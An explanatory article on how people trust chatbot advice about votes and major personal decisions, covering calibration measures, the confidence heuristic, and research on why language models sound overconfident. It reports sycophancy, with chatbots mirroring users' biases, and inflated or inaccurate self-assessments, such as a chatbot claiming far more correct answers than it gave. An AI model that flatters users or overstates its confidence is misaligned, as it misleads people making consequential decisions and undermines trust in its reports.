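# Trust in chatbot advice on votes and other major personal decisions: confident tone, accuracy and reliance

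## What it means for trust in advice to match its accuracy

The most widely used chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are programs that answer in conversation. They run on language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. People ask them for facts and for help at work, and increasingly for advice on decisions with lasting consequences, such as whom to vote for, whether to see a doctor, whether to leave a job or a partner, and how to invest. Researchers study why people accept this advice, and whether a chatbot's confident tone leads them to accept more of it than its accuracy warrants. To answer the second question, they need to compare how likely people think an answer is to be right with how often such answers are right, which is much easier for some decisions than for others.

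Surveys give a rough idea of how many people ask chatbots for advice. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of US adults, 20% said they ever use chatbots for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, put the share who ask about elections at 8%. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, used consumer surveys and usage data to estimate that up to 20% of language model users regularly ask for personal advice. These figures don't show how many people go on to do what the chatbot suggests.

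### Trust and reliance

Robert Siebelink, a 54-year-old Democrat in Corona, California, had 61 candidates for governor to choose from in 2026. He uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values. He narrowed the governor's race to two Democrats, Xavier Becerra and Tom Steyer, asked Claude about strategy, and chose Becerra. The whole ballot took him less than half an hour. "That's the most informed voting that I have ever done," he said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), first published in The New York Times.

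Siebelink showed both trust and reliance, which are different. Trust is a person's belief that an adviser's answers are likely to be right or helpful. Reliance is acting on the advice or adopting the answer, whether or not the person claims to trust it. Another voter in the same story, Chris Johnson of Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's primary was the most libertarian, and it named Brad Raffensperger, a Republican running for governor. "I am not sure that everything was correct," Johnson said afterwards. It isn't clear from the story whether he voted for Raffensperger, but if he did, he relied on advice he didn't fully trust.

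The distinction between trust and reliance is older than chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It treats reliance as behaviour, which trust guides but does not determine. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or decide that using it isn't worth the effort. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that a person with little trust in a system may still have to rely on it. A voter with 61 names to consider and one free evening is in a similar position. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do, and following advice is weak evidence of believing it.

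Overreliance is adopting advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Lee and See describe cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Underreliance on chatbots gets less attention, but it also has drawbacks. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the Times that one has to ask what the alternative is, since few voters will spend hours researching their choices at the county clerk's office.

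Whether someone has over-relied on advice depends on whether the advice was wrong, so people cannot simply report their own over-reliance. In a May 2026 poll published in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 39% of users said they were growing overly dependent on language models for answers. This figure reflects unease, since some of those users may have been getting excellent answers while some of the untroubled majority may have been acting on bad ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes overreliance as typically unintentional, which is another reason to doubt that people can count their own cases.

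Experimenters usually handle this by asking for a decision twice. The participant answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. The informative cases are those where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What the case shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected an error |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
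| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person was right to resist |

Without a participant's first answer, researchers cannot tell whether a wrong chatbot caused the participant's mistake or the participant would have made it alone. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure. But 20 of the 22 also recruited lay people or online crowd workers, and in about half, the researchers acknowledged that participants lacked the relevant expertise or had no real stake in the task. The procedure also fits Siebelink's case badly because he went to Claude to form a first answer, so he had none to revise.

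### Calibration and discrimination

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an adviser matches how often the adviser is right. Lee and See plot it on a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical. Trust is well calibrated along the diagonal, points above it are overtrust, and points below it are distrust.

Researchers measure trust by asking people for a probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The participant's estimate is the user confidence. The model also assigns a probability to its own answer, called the model confidence, which researchers can often extract from the system but users normally never see. Users see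 only the expressed confidence, which is how sure the chatbot's wording sounds. These three can differ widely. In an invented example that Steyvers and colleagues use to explain their method, the model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.46, a person who reads the explanation puts it at 0.95, and the answer is wrong.

A single case like that proves little, since someone who is 95% sure ought to be wrong one time in twenty. Calibration is a property of many judgements taken together. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the judgements into bins by confidence (all the ratings between 90% and 100%, say), compares average confidence with actual accuracy inside each bin, and averages the differences, giving fuller bins more weight:

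$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of judgements, *M* is the number of bins and |*B*ₘ| is the number of judgements in bin *m*; conf is the average confidence in the bin, and acc is the share of its answers that were right. Suppose a user is 90% sure of each of 50 answers, of which 60% are right, and 60% sure of each of another 50, of which 50% are right. Her error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20, which means her confidence differs from the chatbot's accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points.

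The measure does not show whether a user trusts the chatbot too much or too little. A sceptic who was 30% sure of each of the first 50 answers and 40% sure of each of the rest would also score 0.20, even though she underrates the chatbot and the first user overrates it. The measure also needs a lot of data. Each participant in the Steyvers experiments rated 40 answers, too few to fill the bins, so the researchers calculated the error for whole groups. Within a group, one person's overestimates can cancel out another's underestimates.

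A more serious limitation is that a user can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which answers to act on. Suppose another user learns that the chatbot gets 55 of these 100 answers right, and rates every answer at 55%. Her calibration error is zero, but she lacks discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Lee and See call a similar quality resolution. Trust has low resolution when large differences in what a system can do produce only small differences in how far people trust it.

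Steyvers and colleagues measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer has a higher rating than every wrong one. The first user's 100 ratings cover 55 right answers and 45 wrong ones, which make 2,475 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 750 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 500, and the remaining 1,225 are ties. Counting each tie as half, as is usual, gives an AUC of 0.55. She feels much surer of some answers than of others, but her confidence is almost no help in telling which answers are right.

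People can also have high discrimination, meaning they tell right answers from wrong ones well, and still be terribly calibrated. Someone who had 99% confidence in every right answer and 95% in every wrong one would have a perfect AUC and a calibration error of about 0.42. She would rank every right answer above every wrong one, but if she acted on anything above 90%, she would follow all the bad advice along with the good.

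The same two measures apply to the model's confidence, so users can be compared with the model. The calibration gap is how much further users' confidence is from the chatbot's accuracy than the model's confidence is. The discrimination gap is how much worse users are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A large discrimination gap is the more interesting finding because it means the model's confidence contains usable information about its likely errors that its wording doesn't convey.

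### Facts, forecasts and fit with one's values

This arithmetic works only if someone can mark each answer right or wrong. The Steyvers experiments used exam questions and trivia, which have known answers. Choices on a ballot can be marked only in part, if at all, and most major decisions mix questions of fact with forecasts and questions about what the person values.

Accuracy is simplest to define for facts, such as the deadline for voter registration, a candidate's voting record or the notice period in a job contract. A chatbot's answer is accurate if it agrees with the record, and the user can often check it before acting. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore voter in the Times story, opened some of the links in Claude's summary of his ballot before he filled it in. But checking takes time, and saving time is much of the appeal. Powers spent about an hour on a task that had taken him perhaps 20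 hours at the previous election. A user who skips the check may not learn that a deadline was wrong until they are turned away at the polling station.

A chatbot is making a forecast when it says whether a job will suit someone or which of two candidates has the better chance. Forecasts are accurate if their stated probabilities hold up over many cases, so that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of a forecast's accuracy, even when it comes quickly. Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles Democrat, wanted her primary vote for mayor to help stop the Republican Spencer Pratt, and Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and both Bass and Raman advanced to the general election. Taylor got the result she wanted, but a vote for Raman might have served her equally well. Outcome feedback, meaning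 learning after the event whether advice was correct, is similarly limited in most personal decisions. It can take months or years, and it covers only the option the person took, so someone who accepts a job offer on a chatbot's advice never finds out how the old job would have gone.

Whether advice fits a person's values is harder still to judge. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a parent choosing between a promotion and more time with the children. An adviser could recommend family time because being present matters, or because saying no now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. It could also recommend the promotion because the money will support the family. They note that such cases may have no single objectively correct answer. The closest thing to accurate advice is advice that agrees with the person's own priorities,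 and somebody has to decide how to establish those.

Park and colleagues used a standard 21-item survey of values to estimate which decisions would suit their 121 participants. For each of eight everyday dilemmas, they treated the option tied to the participant's higher-scoring value as the one those values favoured. Participants then chose which of three AI advisers they would rather ask. They most often picked the adviser that argued from their values to the opposite conclusion, in 40% of choices, about eight percentage points ahead of the adviser that matched both their values and the favoured decision. This is not what we would expect if people judged advice by whether it reached the favoured decision. Participants may have wanted a challenge from someone who shared their concerns, or the questionnaire may have misjudged what they would decide; the researchers caution that one value can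 motivate different actions. Either way, a score for "fit" depends heavily on the standard used to measure it. For elections, some countries have a public standard in the voting advice application, a questionnaire tool that matches a voter's stated views to party positions by a published method. Researchers can compare a chatbot's recommendations with its results.

The user has no such check afterward, since no later event can show Siebelink that Steyer was the better match for his values. He may come to regret his vote, but by then his values or Becerra may have changed. A second opinion helps somewhat. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and political persuasion, gave a chatbot the video of a school board forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. He then discussed his picks with friends who followed local politics more closely, and they endorsed his reasoning.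 Rand also warned that these systems tend to mirror a user's biases. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user sycophancy. It is especially harmful here because an answer that echoes the user's own framing will feel like a good fit whether or not it is one.

Siebelink's half hour with the chatbot covered questions of fact (what the candidates stood for), forecast (the strategic question about Becerra and Steyer) and fit (which candidate matched his values). Lee and See would want his trust to vary across the three, a quality they call functional specificity. The chatbot's prose gives him little help with that if it sounds equally sure throughout, and people tend to take a confident manner as a sign of knowledge.

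When advice cannot be checked against a known correct answer, researchers can still test whether it left people better off. Luettgau and colleagues did this in a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Two to three weeks after participants had a single conversation with a chatbot, the researchers asked whether they had followed its advice and separately measured their well-being. Such a trial can show whether advice helps on average, but not whether the advice a particular participant followed was right. Three weeks is also a short time to judge the effects of a decision such as changing careers.

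## Why people take confidence as a sign of knowledge

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort and often works. Researchers documented the confidence heuristic with human advisers years before people could ask chatbots for voting advice.

In some of the best-known experiments, Paul Price and Eric Stone showed college students forecasts from two fictional financial advisers, each of whom estimated the chances that 24 stocks would rise. Sah, Moore and MacCoun explain in *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013) that the advisers always agreed on whether a stock was likely to rise and were both right on 18 of the 24. They differed only in how sure they sounded. If the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the extreme adviser gave it 80%. Two thirds of the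 students said they would rather hire the extreme adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). Price and Stone published three such experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004) and reported that the extreme adviser's confidence also affected how often students thought he had been right.

The students may have had a better reason for their choice than this suggests. Both advisers leaned the same way, so the extreme adviser's number was closer to the outcome for all 18 stocks they got right and further from it for only the six they got wrong. A student who compared the advisers stock by stock could fairly conclude that the extreme one did better more often. Price and Stone suggested that students might have liked his forecasts because they were easier to tell apart. The students also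 seem to have had no money at stake, so they had little reason to study his record closely.

Other psychologists used real conversations. In a judge-adviser experiment, one participant (the judge) makes a decision after hearing from another (the adviser). Van Swol and Sniezek tested five factors that might lead judges to take advice, including their trust in the adviser and the adviser's accuracy. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) note in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* that only the adviser's confidence predicted whether judges took the advice. But Sah and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments by Van Swol and Sniezek, advisers earned more when judges were right, and both sides knew it. The advisers who sounded sure also tended to be right, so judges had good reason to follow them.

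Pulford and colleagues tested whether the heuristic leads people to good decisions. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photos. Each student had a composite picture of the suspect that the partner could not see. One picture was a good likeness and the other resembled nobody in the photos. Each student earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed. The student with the good likeness prevailed in 61% of trials and the partner in 32%. In a pilot study, people working alone with a poor likeness chose the right face only 7% of the time. After talking to a better-informed partner, students with the same poor likenesses chose it 60% of the time.

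When the pairs judged faces, they could discuss features such as ears and eyebrows, so they may have persuaded each other partly by giving reasons. The researchers therefore switched to a task with little to argue about, judging which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. On this task, the better-informed partner prevailed in 86% of trials in an experiment with 82 people and in 85% in another with 78. The researchers paid pairs for agreeing even on a wrong answer, which gave the less informed partner an extra reason to defer.

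In the last experiment, some pairs talked face to face and others typed messages from separate rooms. This made no significant difference, so people can evidently pick up confidence from text alone. The typists rarely discussed how sure they were. Instead, the better-informed partner usually answered first (in 73% of trials across both groups). People who answered first or had more dominant personalities also tended to prevail when their evidence was weak, so the heuristic sometimes favored the wrong person.

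### Confident speakers who turn out to be wrong

Confidence can also make people less credible when they turn out to be wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people judged two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one unsure. They initially found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unsure witness more credible, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. An error does more harm to a witness who was confident about it, because it suggests that their confidence is a poor guide to everything else they say.

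Sah and colleagues tried to reconcile this result with Price and Stone's. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photos of their heads and shoulders. Each participant had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body photo. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% sure, and was either right or wrong about the first five photos. Participants learned the true weight each time. They rated confident advisers as slightly more credible than unsure ones if the advisers had been accurate (4.00 out of 5 against 3.67), but less credible if they had been inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84).

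A second study with 377 people varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser had been. When they could not, they rated accurate and inaccurate advisers about equally, and moved their own estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure but only 60% of the way towards an unsure one's. Participants rated confident, accurate advisers as less credible without feedback (3.54) than with it (4.41), but followed them about equally closely in both cases. Confidence seems to have affected their reliance more than their stated trust.

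A third group could buy feedback on their adviser for one lottery ticket. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% bought it at least once, against 35% of those with a confident one. This may be the most worrying finding, because it means confidence discourages people from checking whether it is justified. Among those who never bought feedback, confident advisers moved estimates 83% of the way towards the advice and unsure ones 42%. People chose whether to buy, though, so the two kinds of participant may have differed in other ways.

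How a speaker expresses confidence also affects whether people still choose them after learning they were wrong. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, asked 444 people to choose a partner for a task with a cash prize, reading emotions from faces. Some read statements in which one candidate claimed to have done better than the vast majority in a practice round and the other expected to have scored below average. Others watched videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds, one sprawling and speaking boldly, the other hunched and timid. In both groups, just over two thirds chose the confident candidate. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. Among those who had read the statements, 60% now chose the cautious candidate, but 67% of those who had watched the videos still chose the confident one.

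The researchers attribute this to plausible deniability. The candidate in the video never claimed to have done well, so his low score did not contradict anything he had said. In a later experiment, confident body language did count against a candidate when it clearly referred to their performance. A chatbot communicates in words, but much of its apparent confidence comes from fluent, orderly prose, and it may never say how sure it is. Users who discover an error may therefore judge the chatbot more like the man in the video than like the candidate who boasted. This inference is drawn from research on people, and these experiments did not test it.

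### When the heuristic is reasonable

Some psychologists doubt that a mental shortcut explains these results. Tenney and two colleagues proposed in 2008 that people presume a speaker is well calibrated until they have evidence to the contrary. Sah and colleagues point out that both accounts predict the same behaviour when people have no feedback. Their predictions differ once people learn of a speaker's errors, and the results in those cases mostly favour the presumption. People may have to learn how to use such evidence. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults discredited poorly calibrated speakers, while five- and six-year-olds did not.

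*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers who made several forecasts could appear more expert by lowering their average confidence, as long as they varied it more from one forecast to the next. Someone who judges advisers this way would be suspicious of a chatbot that sounded equally sure of everything.

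The confidence heuristic also has a theoretical defence. Thomas and McFadyen, who proposed it before Price and Stone independently gave it the same name, showed mathematically that it lets people pool their knowledge efficiently. Their argument requires that everyone involved wants the same outcome and that speakers express confidence in proportion to their knowledge. Pulford and colleagues use a used-car dealer to illustrate a case where the first condition isn't met. The dealer may well know more about the car than the buyer, but he wants to sell it.

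Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the second condition. It gives the probability that an adviser who sounds sure is right:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{sure})=\frac{P(\text{sure}\mid\text{right})\,P(\text{right})}{P(\text{sure}\mid\text{right})\,P(\text{right})+P(\text{sure}\mid\text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a human adviser is right 60% of the time, and sounds sure in 80% of her right answers and 40% of her wrong ones. The calculation is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.16), so her confident answers deserve 75% belief. Now suppose a chatbot is also right 60% of the time, but sounds sure in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. These chatbot figures are illustrative, not measurements. For every 100 answers, the two compare as follows:

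| Adviser | Sounds sure, right | Sounds sure, wrong | Chance of being right when sounding sure | Chance of being right when sounding unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48 | 16 | 75% | 33% |
| Chatbot | 57 | 36 | 61% | 43% |

A listener should be only 61% sure that a confident answer from the chatbot is right. Someone who interprets its confidence as they would a person's will be 75% sure, which is 14 points too high. They will make this mistake on 93 answers out of 100 and be about 10 points too sceptical of the other seven.

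The human sounds sure twice as often when she is right as when she is wrong, so her sounding sure is evidence that she is right. The chatbot sounds sure almost as often when it is wrong as when it is right, so its tone should barely change the listener's starting estimate of a 60% chance that the answer is right. If a listener ranked answers by tone alone, the AUC, which measures how well tone separates right answers from wrong ones, would be 0.70 for the human and 0.525 for the chatbot, where 0.5 is guessing.

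The 14-point error also depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If a chatbot used the same tone but was right 90% of the time, about 90% of its confident answers would be correct, and a listener who put their chance of being correct at 75% would trust it too little. A listener cannot tell the two chatbots apart by tone alone.

Human confidence can also lose its value as evidence. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a police officer might tell a witness who has hesitantly picked someone from a line-up that the choice was correct. The remark makes the witness more confident without adding anything to what the witness saw, and by the trial a jury may see an honest witness identify the wrong person with great conviction.

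### Human checks that are weaker with a chatbot

Hesitation is one check on human confidence. A friend who doesn't know the answer may pause, say so, or wait for someone else to suggest one, as the less informed partners usually did in the last experiment by Pulford and colleagues. A chatbot answers when asked, whether or not it has good grounds for its answer. It can still express doubt in words, but the user has to rely on those words matching how likely it is to be wrong.

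People also check an adviser's confidence against their reputation. They know which of their friends are good with money and which have been wrong before. They judge chatbots by their records too, and Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that a helpful record raised trust in chatbots more than in human advisers. But the same chatbot will answer questions about tax, symptoms and a school board election, and a good record on one is poor evidence about the others. Better information about a chatbot's record can help people decide how far to trust it. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants trusted an overconfident AI system less when helped to judge how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy.

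People who get no feedback can still judge an adviser by whether it agrees with opinions they hold confidently. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* found that people could learn an adviser's accuracy this way if its errors were independent of their own, but that correlated errors distorted their trust. Sycophancy creates such a correlation. If a chatbot goes along with a user's misunderstanding of a candidate's position, the user will count its agreement as evidence that it is reliable.

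The risk of losing clients or friends if they are caught being wrong also helps keep human advisers honest. Economists call a claim "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it, and this risk makes an adviser's confident claim less like cheap talk. A chatbot has no job or friendships to lose. The company that runs it has a reputation to protect, but it will probably never hear of one bad answer about a job offer.

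Users do lose trust in machines when they see them make errors. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet on an AI system's answers and found that even a few confidently wrong ones damaged trust, which recovered very slowly. But these participants found out when the system was wrong. A voter who accepts a chatbot's confident choice of candidate may never see an error that would lower their trust.

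## How sure chatbots sound and how often they are right

Researchers measure a chatbot's confidence by the probabilities the language model assigns to words, the percentage it gives when asked how sure it is, and the tone of its prose. These measures often indicate different levels of confidence in the same answer.

### Word probabilities, stated percentages and tone

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each word that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D just before the model answers. If B has a probability of 0.8, the model's confidence in B is 80%. Researchers can also show the model a finished answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the word "true". This measure, called P(True), also works for short written answers.

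Companies don't always release these probabilities, which can also mislead when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that once the reasoning has named C as the answer, the probability of C is no longer much of a guide to whether C is right.

A chatbot can state its confidence as a percentage, but that percentage is generated text like the rest of its answer, and it closely resembles the way people talk about odds. When Michael and colleagues asked for confidence on a forecasting task, ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so in 61%. The percentage also depends on how the question is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer,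 Rossi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash rate the same answers again after changing the wording. The ratings moved by four to eight percentage points on average, and for between 4% and 9% of the answers, the rating crossed an 80% threshold.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured chatbots' tone by counting hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe") and expressions of certainty ("I'm 100% certain") in their answers. The study tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 284 exam questions in 2023. When asked plainly, the models used either kind of phrase in only 5% of answers, and the study also found that people take an unmarked answer as a confident one. With 48 other prompts, most of which told the model to signal its certainty, 20% of answers contained an expression of certainty and 14% a hedge. The answers expressing certainty were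 right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%, while guessing would score 25%. The wording therefore gave some indication of accuracy, but nearly half of the answers expressing certainty were wrong. All nine models are now long out of date, so these figures are historical.

The three readings differ partly because developers train them in different ways. The first stage of training directly adjusts the word probabilities. The tone comes largely from later stages, in which people or other programs judge whole answers.

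### How training discourages hedging

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts the next word in a huge body of text and is scored on the probability it gave to the word that came next. If its probabilities were systematically too high, lowering them would improve its score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities, meaning ones that match how often the model is right. They reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after later stages.

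A calibrated model still makes mistakes. In a second paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that under idealised conditions a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since it appears many times. The researchers mention town meeting notes as another likely source of facts that appear only once, which suggests that a chatbot answering without looking anything up is less reliable about a school board candidate than about a president.

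*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six publicly available models before and after the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a chatbot. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy rose by about four percentage points, but the average calibration error roughly tripled, from 0.06 to 0.19. It reached 0.22 in the chat format that ordinary users get.

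Much of the overconfidence seems to come from preference training, a later stage in which developers adjust the model towards answers that people like better. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) measured four families of small open models just before and just after this stage. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by nine percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Preference training had mostly inflated the models' probabilities without destroying the information in them. When Moon rescaled each model's probabilities with a single number, the extra calibration error almost disappeared, and the models still ranked their right answers above their wrong ones about as well as before.

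Preference training begins with human raters choosing the better of two answers. Zhou and colleagues searched public collections of these comparisons and found hedges in 5.0% of the rejected answers and 4.5% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected answers (2.9% against 2.7%). The raters therefore preferred plain statements to both hedges and expressions of certainty.

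Developers cannot ask people to judge every answer, so they train a second program, a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. They then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues tested one reward model on questions about capital cities, with replies that opened in different ways. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the GPT-3 family, versions trained without a reward model hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the version trained with one did the opposite.

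Raters may have rejected hedged answers partly because those answers are wrong more often. But that cannot explain the results of a second test. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) kept the answer the same and changed only the confidence score attached to it. The reward models scored the more confident version higher, even when raters had originally rejected the answer. All of this evidence comes from models and rating data from 2024 or earlier. It shows how training on human ratings can produce confident prose, but not how much that training contributes to the tone of a chatbot released in late 2026.

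### Why tests reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues also blame the way developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 40% chance of being right therefore scores 0.4 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know", and even a 1% chance makes guessing the better choice. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

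A penalty for wrong answers changes the sums. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing beats abstaining only when

$$p-(1-p)L>0,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% if a wrong answer loses three points and to 90% if it loses nine. A model with a 40% chance of being right would lose an average of 0.2 points by guessing under the one-point penalty (0.4 − 0.6) and 1.4 points under the three-point penalty (0.4 − 1.8).

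Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how much the choice of scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 obscure factual questions, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini answered almost everything, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. From these figures one can work out the points per 100 questions under different penalties:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | A model that never answers |
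|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 1 point | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| 3 points | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If errors are penalized, GPT-5-mini scores much higher, though both models would have scored better by not answering any questions.

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With Grok 4, the remedy cut wrong answers from about 47% to 15%, but accuracy also fell, from 49% to 36%. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy would have rejected the remedy. The researchers propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain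 when there is one. When they did this, all four models abstained more as the penalty rose. Without the remedy, they still guessed so much that at penalties of three and nine points they scored worse than a model that never answers.

The scoring argument explains why chatbots fail to admit ignorance better than it explains why they sound confident. A marker who checks only whether the answer is right will give "probably 1846" the same point as "1846", so such tests give developers no reason to add or remove the "probably". The pressure against hedged wording seems to come mainly from raters and reward models.

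### Measurements of the gap

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. Most were overconfident on logic puzzles and when judging whether a supplied answer was made up, but underconfident on easy science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Confidence falls as questions get harder, but accuracy falls faster.

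To test this on questions whose difficulty they could control, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die. The models also gave the chance that the guess was within one, five, ten or twenty years of the truth. The real probabilities came from US life tables. The average stated chance of being within one year was 34%, but the true figure was 10%. For twenty years, the average stated chance was 81% and the true figure was 92%. The reasoning models did much better than the others, with an average calibration error of 0.04 against 0.15. This is encouraging for forecasts, but life expectancy is unusually well documented, the models may have seen the tables in training, and no such tables exist for how a new job or a separation will turn out.

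People are also better than chatbots at learning from a task how well they did. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University news story by Bittel, describes a comparison led by Trent Cash. People and four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, and Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku) answered trivia questions, predicted American football games and Academy Awards, and identified sketches in a game like Pictionary. Both groups were overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, the people lowered their estimates. Cash gives the example of someone who expects 18 right answers, gets 15, and then guesses 16. The chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident. Gemini predicted that it would identify about ten of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.

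Cash's team gathered the data over two years and used updated versions as they came out, so the problem was not limited to one release. Some of the models date from when Gemini was still called Bard, though, and the sketching result is an extreme case. ChatGPT identified 12.5 of the 20 sketches, about as many as people did. High stated confidence is less informative than low, but Cash still advises users to ask a chatbot how sure it is, because an admission of low confidence is a good reason not to trust the answer.

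Chatbots may give inflated numbers partly because they are rating their own work. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The same answer appeared either as the chatbot's earlier reply or in the user's message. The models rated it higher when it appeared as their own, by 16 percentage points on P(True), by 18 when they stated a percentage, and by 27 when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". The increase was under two points for the larger Llama 3.1 model's stated percentages, but 46 points for one of the Qwen3 models on the verbal scale.

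The researchers had the chatbot rate all four options in turn, so the bias is towards answers placed in the chatbot's turn of the conversation, not necessarily towards answers it would have chosen. One might expect the opposite from sycophancy, which should make a model rate the user's answer higher. The finding suggests a simple remedy, which is to present the chatbot's answer as the user's before asking for a rating. In these tests that reduced the calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the measure, with no retraining.

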